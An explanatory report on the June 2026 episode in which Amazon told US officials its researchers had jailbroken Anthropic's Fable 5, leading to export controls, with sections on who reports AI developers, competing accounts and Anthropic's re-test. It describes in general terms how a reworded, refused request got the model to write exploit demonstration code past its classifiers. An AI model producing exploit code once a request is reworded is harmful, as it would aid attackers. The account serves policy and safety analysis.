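# When competitors and investors report a frontier AI developer to government

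## Who can report an AI developer, and by what routes

On 11 June 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safety restrictions on Fable 5, the newest model from the AI company Anthropic. The next evening the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the episode. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, rents it computing power and builds AI models of its own, so its report raises the question of who can report an AI developer to government, what they know, and what interest they have in the result.

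Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A reporting party is a person or company that tells a public authority about a developer's conduct or product.

### Models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A model of this kind is a program whose answers depend on billions or trillions of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on enormous quantities of text and other data. People then rank sample answers, and further training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. Most leading American developers keep the weights private and sell access through an app or an interface that other companies' software can use. Outsiders can therefore see the model's inputs and outputs, but very little of how it gets from one to the other.

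Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Fable 5's safeguards had to keep ordinary programmers from using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive areas of biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards. Anthropic trains the model to decline some requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation and block requests or answers that look harmful, and staff look for patterns of misuse afterwards. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some requests it believes are probably harmless, a range it calls the safety margin. A wider margin catches more dangerous requests but also interrupts more ordinary programming.

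A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards are meant to block. In Anthropic's scheme, a minor jailbreak gets only as far as the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole range of them. Someone who reports "a jailbreak" to an official may mean any of these. People also disagree about whether some findings count as jailbreaks at all. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) reported a cybersecurity executive's view that the research behind the June order was defensive work. The industry has no agreed scale of severity. Anthropic has proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score how much the technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it serves, how little effort it takes to use and how easily someone could find it.

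### Who can observe a developer

Six kinds of party are well placed to notice a problem with an AI developer or its model. They differ in how much of the developer's internal work they can see and in how reporting it would affect them.

| Position | What it typically sees | What it may gain by reporting | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee or contractor | Internal tests, unreleased models, the reasons for decisions | A danger removed; sometimes a reward | The job, and perhaps a career in the field |
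| Rival developer | The released product, which its own experts can test | Customers, if the product leaves the market | Credibility; freedom from whatever rule follows |
| Shareholder | Finances and plans, as far as its contract allows | Protection against a costlier accident later | Part of the value of its stake |
| Cloud host | Computing needs and usage; sometimes technical details of the model | Less risk that criminals misuse a model on its machines | The developer's spending; other clients' trust |
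| Business customer | The model's behaviour on the customer's own work | A repaired product | A service it has built its own products on |
| Outside tester | Answers to deliberate attacks, sometimes before release | Reputation, sometimes payment | Early access to the next model |

A cloud company that hosts an AI developer can also learn confidential information about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, ordered five companies to hand over documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The resulting FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that in one partnership or another, the host could see model specifications, development methods, finances, customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. At least one host received advance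 notice of important decisions. At least one partnership let the two companies place staff in each other's teams, and one respondent called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. The FTC blacked out many of the details that would identify the companies, and their documents run only to September 2024, so the report doesn't show which of these rights Amazon has over Anthropic today.

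Amazon's researchers made the June finding by prompting a model that Anthropic had already released. A rival or a business customer with the same skills could have done this too, without that kind of access.

Shareholders can invest heavily in a developer and still have almost no say over it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, describes a class of shares held mainly by strategic business partners that carries no votes except where the law requires them. A company the founders own will hold 50.1% of the general vote, and a separate trust will choose most of the directors. If an investor with non-voting shares dislikes a safety decision, it can argue with management or sell its shares. If neither is enough, it has to look for help outside the company.

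Outside testers sometimes work by invitation. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Invited testers learn things before the public does, but they rely on the developer for the next invitation and have less freedom than uninvited testers, who have to wait for the release.

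### One company in several positions

A few companies hold several of these positions at once because training is so expensive. In an April 2024 interview that FTC staff cite, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each and that he expected costs of $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Few companies own enough computers for that. Those that do also have money to invest, products that can use the models, and AI research of their own. So the host invests in the developer, the developer commits much of the money to renting the host's machines, and the host sells the finished model to its own customers.

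Amazon has financial and commercial ties to two rival AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Fortune (2026) valued its stake in Anthropic at $74.2 billion on paper, using a February share price far below that of later fundraising. Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion over a decade on Amazon's chips and cloud services, and Amazon was reselling Anthropic's models through its Bedrock service. Also in February, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon's cloud business would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's system for managing teams of AI agents. As part of that deal, Amazon invested $15 billion in OpenAI and promised $35 billion more on certain conditions, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*.

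Other companies also have overlapping ties to Anthropic. Google and Microsoft also back Anthropic, as Fortune noted, and Google trains models that compete with Anthropic's. SpaceX competes with Anthropic through its Grok assistant, and Anthropic pays it $15 billion a year for computing power under a contract that runs to May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure*.

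A company like Amazon has conflicting interests in reporting Anthropic to the government. If officials take an Anthropic model off the market, Amazon may gain as a maker of models and an investor in OpenAI, but it loses as Anthropic's shareholder, cloud provider and reseller. No one, including the official who hears the report, can infer the company's motive from its position alone.

### Where a report can go

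The most direct route is to report to the developer itself. Herrera and Nolan found that Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw before Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to anyone in government. After the June order, Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers submit flaws, to collect reports of suspected jailbreaks of Fable 5. Employees may be able to report internally. Microsoft's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), offers staff the option of anonymity and protection from retaliation, which means dismissal, a lawsuit or loss of business as punishment for reporting. The developer can repair a fault faster than anyone else, but it also decides whether a reported fault is real.

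A formal channel is a way to report to an authority under published rules on who may report, what happens next and how the reporter is protected. A regulator's reporting office is the usual example. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes channels for sending disclosures securely, and perhaps anonymously, to a designated government body or a company's own board. Who may use a channel, and with what protection, depends on the statute.

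An informal channel is a private call, meeting or message to an official, with no published procedure or record. Jassy used this route when he raised the flaw with White House officials on a call scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. That speed is the best argument for informal contact, since attackers could use a flaw before a formal report is processed.

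The drawback is that outsiders can't reconstruct what happened. It is unclear whether Amazon volunteered its finding or answered a request. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cited a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice and that it does not share the details. The developer may also struggle to answer a complaint it has not seen in writing. Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no specifics and that officials had described their evidence only verbally, although by then it had reviewed a report it believed was the source. It asked for a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an obvious interest in asking for this, but a published procedure would also have helped Amazon by showing what it had reported and whether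 the government had requested it.

A lawsuit is slower and more public. The plaintiff usually has to show that the developer injured it in a way the law recognises, which a company concerned only about public safety may be unable to do. If the case goes forward, the developer can reply and the judge can order both sides to produce documents.

Journalists can't order a developer to do anything, but they can protect a source's name and make a complaint public. People also go public without journalists. In 2024, several current and former employees of frontier developers and other AI researchers signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The routes often overlap. Within days of the June order, people close to Amazon, Anthropic and the government were all giving reporters their versions of events.

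### Companies and whistleblowers

"Whistleblower" properly means an individual, usually an employee or contractor, who discloses wrongdoing or danger learned about through work. A company that reports another company is not a whistleblower, though people sometimes call it one. The Amazon researchers who found the flaw were not whistleblowers either, because they worked for the company that reported it and had no complaint against their employer.

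Whether a report comes from an employee or a company matters because whistleblower law developed in response to the power employers have over their staff. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law of 2002, protects employees who take evidence of corporate fraud to the authorities. As *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, most such statutes penalise an employer that dismisses or discriminates against the employee, and the remedies include reinstatement and damages. Reinstatement can't help a company such as Amazon, because it isn't the developer's employee. A developer can retaliate against a company by suing it or taking its business elsewhere, but the company has lawyers and other customers.

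Employees and outside companies also differ in what they know and what they stand to gain. The same article argues that insiders are especially useful because trade secrecy and the opacity of AI systems keep outsiders from getting the information any other way. A company that tests a public product knows less, and it may profit from the complaint in a way few employees could.

Some people who report a developer work for it without being employees. A freelance tester, for example, has no job there to lose but could easily lose the contract. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers extending whistleblower protection to contractors and third parties. It finds that broader coverage may make developers more accountable but costs more, since they may need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements for people they don't employ.

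### What the evidence can show

Press accounts and public statements can establish the order of events and who spoke to whom. They are less reliable on motive, because most of the people who talk favor one side. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull its model, while David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The known cases are also mostly ones where the complaint had some effect. A call that an official ignored leaves no public record, so nobody can use these cases to estimate how often companies complain or how often complaints work.

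Repeating a technical test can settle whether a flaw exists and whether weaker models would give the same answers, but not whether the reporter acted in good faith or the government overreacted. Who repeats the test also matters. Anthropic re-tested Amazon's finding, and it had the most to lose from that finding.

Economic theory predicts what rivals or investors would do if they cared only about certain gains and losses. This helps in judging when to believe a report, as long as real companies resemble the ones in the theory. Statutes and court rulings establish what companies and officials are allowed to do, but provide little evidence of how often they do it.

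Other industries have much longer records of whistleblowing. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) draws on cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, before today's AI models existed, and concludes that rewards, protection and anonymity make whistleblower programmes more effective. Because all thirty cases concern people who came forward, they are useful for understanding how reporting goes but reveal little about what keeps others quiet.

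A company's policy shows what it has promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Microsoft a score of 75% for a strong "speak-up culture" and cited the company's own description of its reporting channels, which doesn't show whether a worried engineer would use them. Surveys provide better evidence of that, because staff can say whether they know of a channel and trust it. Researchers can also run experiments in which they change one feature, such as anonymity, and count how many people report. But participants risk very little, and they may act differently when their own jobs are at stake.

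## Amazon's report on Anthropic's Fable 5, June 2026

By the time Jassy spoke to officials, Anthropic and the US government had already clashed over who should have access to Anthropic's most capable models. The dispute began with Mythos, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026. Mythos can find unknown flaws in software that experts have examined for decades, then combine several into a working attack without help. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and set up Project Glasswing, which gives the model to selected organisations so that they can repair their own software before attackers find the same flaws. Herrera and Nolan count 12 partners at the start, all American technology or financial companies, and about 40 more American software companies that joined after Anthropic consulted US security agencies. Amazon was one of the original 12, so it had access to Mythos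 about two months before its researchers tested Fable 5.

Foreign governments and companies wanted Mythos too, to protect their own systems. Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and officials approved it. Anthropic later told them that about 50 more had received access. The Washington Post reported this from anonymous sources. *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026), citing the Post, adds that Anthropic took several days to name the extra organisations, and that officials began to consider export controls while they waited. One of the organisations was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some outlets identified it as SK Telecom, and SK replied that there was no basis for linking it with China. Anthropic cut off the company's access.

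According to Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, Anthropic announced on 2 June that Glasswing had gained 150 new members. An executive order issued the same day set up a voluntary system in which developers can show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the order explicitly avoids a licensing regime, partly because David Sacks wanted to keep the biggest companies from shaping the rules in their own favour.

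### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, but only a few Glasswing partners got Mythos 5.

Officials knew the release was coming, but Anthropic and the administration describe the officials' consent differently. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government several times and heard no objection. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic said it had received explicit approval. An administration official complained in the same article that Anthropic had distributed the model knowing someone could jailbreak it. Anthropic had said at the launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

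Amazon's researchers started testing Fable 5 once it was released. They prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

On Thursday 11 June Jassy took the finding to White House officials and then to Bessent. Bessent was leading the government's response to Mythos, largely because attackers with such a model might threaten the financial system. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including other companies' models. Axios reported that Amazon shared its written findings with officials that night, and that other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

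Accounts differ on how Friday 12 June began. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at Anthropic described a 1 pm Eastern Time call in which officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Amodei and senior officials spoke several times that day, and Politico reported that Bessent told Amodei directly that he was making a bad decision.

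Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, nearly three hours after the deadline. Anthropic would need a licence to export or re-export Fable 5 or Mythos 5, or to transfer either model to a foreign national inside the United States. The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. By about 10 pm Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

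The time of the letter is fairly certain, since press accounts put it within a few minutes of the time Anthropic gave. The reports of the 1 pm call and the 90-minute limit come from people on Anthropic's side. If officials had already been talking to the company for hours, the ultimatum came at the end of a negotiation. Otherwise, Anthropic had 90 minutes to decide whether to withdraw its main product.

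### How the controls ended

Officials gave different conditions for lifting the order. On Friday an administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps for a few weeks. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote on X on Saturday that the administration wanted to lift the restriction as soon as Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic could patch a particular jailbreak, but it had no control over the government's defences, and many security experts think no current model can resist every jailbreak.

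Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. The Commerce Department scheduled a meeting with three of them, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, for Monday 15 June. The company also planned to meet with the CIA and with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Meanwhile, dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter, which Sy and Hudgins quoted on PBS, arguing that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it.

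The tone changed after Trump and Amodei attended the same session of the G7 summit in France on Wednesday. Trump told Axios (2026) afterwards that he thought Amodei was "nice" and "smart". Asked whether Anthropic was a threat to national security, he answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe". By Thursday 18 June, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and to write joint criteria for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

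On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Under the terms Lutnick described, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to help develop standards for future models, and to report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

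Anthropic published a more detailed list of commitments. When a new model materially advances abilities relevant to national security, designated officials will get early access to the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic's engineers will work alongside the government's testers. Anthropic will also tell agencies about significant jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and show them its reports on malicious use before publication. It promised computing power for government research and help with a voluntary industry-wide standard. Anthropic described these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and it had already been working with US agencies on pre-release testing for nearly two years, so it is hard to say how much the government gained that it could not have had by asking.

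Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but interrupts ordinary programming more often. Officials kept some influence over Mythos 5 after 30 June because Anthropic was still coordinating with them on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could regain access.

### Who approached whom

Three accounts describe how Amazon's finding reached the government. On 13 June, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) added a source for one of them by quoting a person close to the White House.

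| Account | Who gives it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Jassy mentioned the flaw on a scheduled call about another subject, and officials sent him to Bessent | Two sources familiar with Amazon, to Herrera and Nolan | How officials came to have Amazon's written findings |
| Amazon contacted officials to report the flaw | Unnamed sources, to Axios; a person close to the White House, to Albergotti | Whether officials had asked Amazon for anything beforehand |
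| The government asked Amazon for feedback on the model | A source familiar with Amazon's discussions, to Politico, as Nolan relays | Who asked, and whether the request came before the tests |

These accounts can overlap. An official might have asked Amazon for its view of the new model early in the week, Jassy might have brought up the result on a call that was already scheduled, and his staff might then have made calls that evening to pass on the report. But both accounts in which Amazon did not set out to report Anthropic come from people familiar with Amazon, while the person close to the White House said Amazon informed the government.

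Amazon's public statement fits any of the three. Its spokesperson told Axios, Fortune, Semafor, GeekWire and other outlets that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks". The spokesperson never said that the government had sought Amazon's counsel in this case, though a reader could easily conclude that it had.

Jassy repeated his warning to a cabinet secretary the same day he first gave it, and Amazon gave officials its findings. Those steps were deliberate, even if he made the first remark "in passing."

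People have interpreted Amazon's motive differently. Trump told Axios, "It was a competitor and a part owner that turned Anthropic in." He said Amazon was very concerned, and he seems to have taken its double role as a reason to believe it. Fortune (2026) asked why a company would report a product it partly owned, and suggested that the charitable explanation was that Amazon's people were genuinely unnerved by what they saw. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched". Other employees regretted never getting to use Fable 5.

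Some of Amazon's conduct suggests it was not trying to damage Anthropic. It told Anthropic about the flaw before telling officials, and Jassy reportedly warned Bessent about every company's models. Amazon stayed out of the negotiations that followed, then helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence. But Fable 5 had been public for only two days when Jassy raised the matter, so Anthropic had little time to respond before officials heard. The only sources for his warning about other companies' models are people familiar with Amazon. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls, but they thought he almost certainly knew that relations between Anthropic and the administration were tense.

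### The other companies that called

Axios attributed the shutdown to calls from Amazon and "at least five other companies", which it did not name. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Jassy was "among tech leaders" who raised concerns with senior officials that week. The Straits Times carried the story as *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). GeekWire's summary of the Axios report gave the total as at least five companies, including Amazon, instead of at least six.

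Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also gives a different account of what the other companies did. It reports that Amazon and five other companies were testing the release and found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the stronger model. Six companies breaking the safeguards separately would be much worse for Anthropic than one company breaking them and five others calling to express concern.

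The evidence suggests that only one jailbreak finding was reported. The official who first explained the order to Axios, on the Friday night, spoke of one other company that claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Sacks mentioned a single trusted partner, and Trump talked only about Amazon. Anthropic said in its statement that evening that it understood one potential jailbreak had been reported to the government. The other callers may have had unpublished tests of their own, or they may have heard about Amazon's. Because these callers have not been named, outsiders cannot tell whether they competed with Anthropic, used its models or held its shares.

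### Whether Amodei refused to fix the flaw

Sacks made the accusation in his post of 13 June, and said the reason was that Amodei did not think the jailbreak was serious. In his view, Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. Sacks was summarising what others had told him, and introduced the account by saying that he had talked to people inside and outside government and "here is what I believe to be true".

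Other people on the government's side gave similar accounts. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that there was no real issue and it would do nothing. Senior White House officials told Politico that they had turned to export controls only after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them. One official told Fox Business that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to the company denied that there was any retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

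Anthropic's side says it never refused to fix anything. The source who spoke to Fox Business said the first call included no details of the flaw.

Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic kept it online until the order arrived, and Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and that people could get the same results from other models. So he did decline to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The claim that he declined to repair it is much weaker. To repair it, Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier, which it described as part of more than two weeks' work with the government. If the 90-minute limit is accurate, Anthropic could hardly have repaired the model that afternoon.

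Anthropic could still have paused Fable 5 while it looked into the problem. The source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had done so. Amazon had also already told Anthropic about the flaw, which weakens the company's complaint about missing details. Anthropic may not have known at first that the officials were calling about this flaw, but it had good reason to guess.

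A week later, Trump spoke more favorably of Amodei than Sacks had, saying that he "responded to us very quickly" and "very responsibly". Trump may have meant the withdrawal and the talks that followed it. If so, he was not contradicting Sacks about Friday afternoon.

### What caused the order

Two officials have spoken on the record about Amazon's part in the decision, and their accounts differ. Trump said that a competitor and part owner had turned Anthropic in. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs the export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns before Lutnick sent the letter.

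Kessler may be right in a narrow sense, since a tip can prompt an evaluation and officials can then act on what they find. But when Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment belonged to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That centre had an agreement with Anthropic to test models before release. If the government raised no objection on 9 June and restricted the model on 12 June, something must have changed its assessment in between. Amazon's report is the best-documented new fact from those three days. Kessler was also defending the order before Congress, which gave him a reason to credit an independent analysis rather than a rival's warning.

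Sacks's account, the first explanation to Axios and Anthropic's later timeline all trace the decision back to the jailbreak report. None of them explains why officials turned to export controls within a day, but four earlier or parallel disputes may help explain it.

#### The Pentagon dispute

Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they failed to agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The label keeps Anthropic's models out of the military and contractors' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic, the first American business to receive the label, sued.

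Sacks wrote that anyone who tied the June order to this dispute was wrong, and a White House official told Axios that the two were completely unrelated. The administration's behaviour in the spring partly supports them. Officials approved 111 organisations for Mythos access and, by Anthropic's account, let the Fable 5 release go ahead. An administration determined to punish Anthropic could have objected to either step. Reuters also described the Pentagon dispute as showing signs of easing.

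The dispute affected how officials saw the company. One told Axios that everybody had called Anthropic a bad actor, and that some colleagues who had wanted to give it a chance were now having doubts. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served briefly in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order targeted Anthropic in particular or came from extreme caution about national security. In August a federal court in California ruled that the supply chain label was unlawful retaliation, according to a timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a page for investors. The ruling is evidence of hostility towards the company earlier in the year, but it did not concern the export order, which officials in another department issued for a different stated reason.

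#### The widened access list

The evidence for the row over Glasswing is better. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the order, after learning that an organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic disputed part of this and said the company had revoked the access without any such threat. The Washington Post's sources also said officials had been considering controls for weeks.

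Gizmodo pointed out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, which had disclosed this itself. His ownership is relevant because the Post's report that the government was already preparing to act makes Amazon's call look less important. But Axios got the same basic fact from the White House.

The scope of the order also fits this explanation. Amazon had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, which doesn't obviously call for restricting Mythos 5, a model that only a few trusted partners could use and that already had fewer safeguards. Americans could also misuse a jailbreak, so Amazon's report doesn't obviously call for restrictions based on nationality. Jimmy Goodrich, a University of California researcher who spoke to Reuters, was puzzled that the order barred even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from research. A government worried about foreign access to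 Mythos would have more reason to write such an order.

The way the models returned is also consistent with officials having two separate worries. Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, returned first and only to American organisations. Fable 5 returned after Anthropic had a classifier to block Amazon's technique. The Commerce Department may also have used export controls simply because they were the quickest power it had. Officials had first asked Anthropic to take the models down altogether, which would have cut off Americans too.

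#### The National Security Agency

The Post also reported that the National Security Agency, which handles US signals intelligence and codebreaking, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, part of the government had already settled on export controls when Amazon supplied a reason to impose them, which would help explain why the government acted so quickly. Unlike the threat over Glasswing, this claim rests only on the Post's anonymous sources. The agency had also not secured the controls by 9 June, which suggests that its arguments were not enough without something new.

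#### Suspected Chinese use

Albergotti's source said the White House acted partly because it suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Nolan, summarising Semafor's reporting, gave a more specific version, in which the group had already used the same jailbreak that Amazon found. Neither version makes clear how the government came to suspect this or what evidence it had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos in the conversations about the jailbreak.

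The suspicion may be a vaguer version of the Glasswing dispute, which is how Gizmodo read it after the Post had described the South Korean company. If so, one worry has been reported as two. If a Chinese group really had used the Fable 5 jailbreak, it must have done so in the three days after the release. Officials would then have had an urgent reason to act on Friday and a strong reason to tell Anthropic, which could have searched its records for the accounts involved.

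#### How much depended on Amazon

The earlier disputes explain why officials distrusted Anthropic and had export controls in mind, but Amazon's report explains the timing, since the government had tolerated all of the older problems up to 9 June. Officials themselves put much of the blame on Anthropic's later reaction, on Friday. Fox Business's sources said the government had told the company that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new executive order, so officials were watching how Anthropic would respond to a safety complaint.

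Whether the order would have come without Amazon depends largely on whether the other companies had findings of their own. If they did, officials would probably have heard of a jailbreak by Friday morning anyway. If they were only repeating Amazon's findings, Amazon's warning was nearly indispensable. A record of when each call came in and what the caller said would largely settle this. The Commerce Department did not have to consult other departments before sending this kind of letter, and Kessler confirmed that no interagency review took place, so there may be no fuller statement of its reasons to release.

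### Statements since July

At the July hearing, Jayapal said the episode raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation and asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. He expected the government to write more rules for releasing frontier models, although he told Keith Self, a Texas Republican, that more regulation did not mean more national security.

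Amazon, Anthropic and BIS did not respond when S&P Global asked them about the hearing. Amazon has said little publicly beyond its June statement. Anthropic has since treated Amazon as a partner. It thanked the companies that helped restore the models and named Amazon first among those drafting the shared scale for jailbreaks.

Anthropic was franker about the government when it had to describe its risks to investors. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported on 2 October that, according to the company's prospectus, government actions and attitudes towards it could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation. Later that month, Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026) highlighted a warning that the company's position on AI safety could bring "disproportionate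 regulatory action". Companies selling shares have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, but Anthropic had by then already lost its two newest models for more than two weeks.

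## Independent checks of the flaw Amazon reported

Amazon's researchers reworded a request that Fable 5 had refused, and the model then did security work that its safeguards were set to block. Anthropic accepts that this worked, but how much an attacker could have gained from it is still disputed. Few people outside the two companies and the government have seen enough to judge.

### What the researchers tested

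The fullest public description of Amazon's paper comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. Anthropic sent her the paper privately and asked for her opinion. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had tried Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, an older line of Anthropic models, on open-source software with flaws already listed in public databases and on new code containing flaws the researchers had planted. She said in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) that the paper discussed no new flaws in real software.

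Known and planted flaws make sense for a quick test because the researchers can check the model's answers. But finding a simple, documented flaw doesn't show that a model can find one that experts have missed for years, which is the ability that made Mythos alarming.

### Anthropic's re-test

Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Amazon's report also contained one piece of code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including GPT-5.4, three versions of Opus, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

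The result for Kimi K2.7 matters most for the export order, because if a Chinese model gives the same answers, barring foreigners from Fable 5 doesn't stop them from getting those answers.

Anthropic chose the models, ran the tests and paid for them while it badly wanted its product back. It published no success rates, so "could" might mean a model succeeds every time or only after many attempts. Still, anyone with Amazon's paper could repeat most of the work, since other companies sell several of these models. Amazon helped review the evidence and has not publicly disputed the result.

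The re-test shows that weaker models could also produce the answers in Amazon's report, but it can't show what the same technique would have gotten from Fable 5 on harder code, where those models fail. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison it published covers only the tasks Amazon chose.

The exploit is also harder to dismiss than the flaws. In early July, Anthropic listed what Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to stop. Anthropic treats finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk work, which Fable 5 often allows. It treats writing exploits as high-risk work, which it expects to block until it can better confirm who is asking. By that standard, Amazon had found something the safeguards were meant to catch. Anthropic nevertheless said the technique unlocked routine defensive work, and Moussouris described the code as scripts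 for testing patches. Such a script often has to trigger the flaw to show that the patch stops it, so a defender and an attacker may want nearly the same code.

### What the repair blocks and costs

The new classifier's success rate of more than 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, so the classifier might do worse against a new variant. Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

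Programmers pay for the repair in extra false alarms, though Anthropic has not said how many.

When Fable 5 blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in the re-test. This is reasonable if the purpose is to restrict access to Mythos's rarer skills, but it would be an odd fix if officials had wanted to stop people from getting this kind of answer at all.

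### Reviewers outside Anthropic

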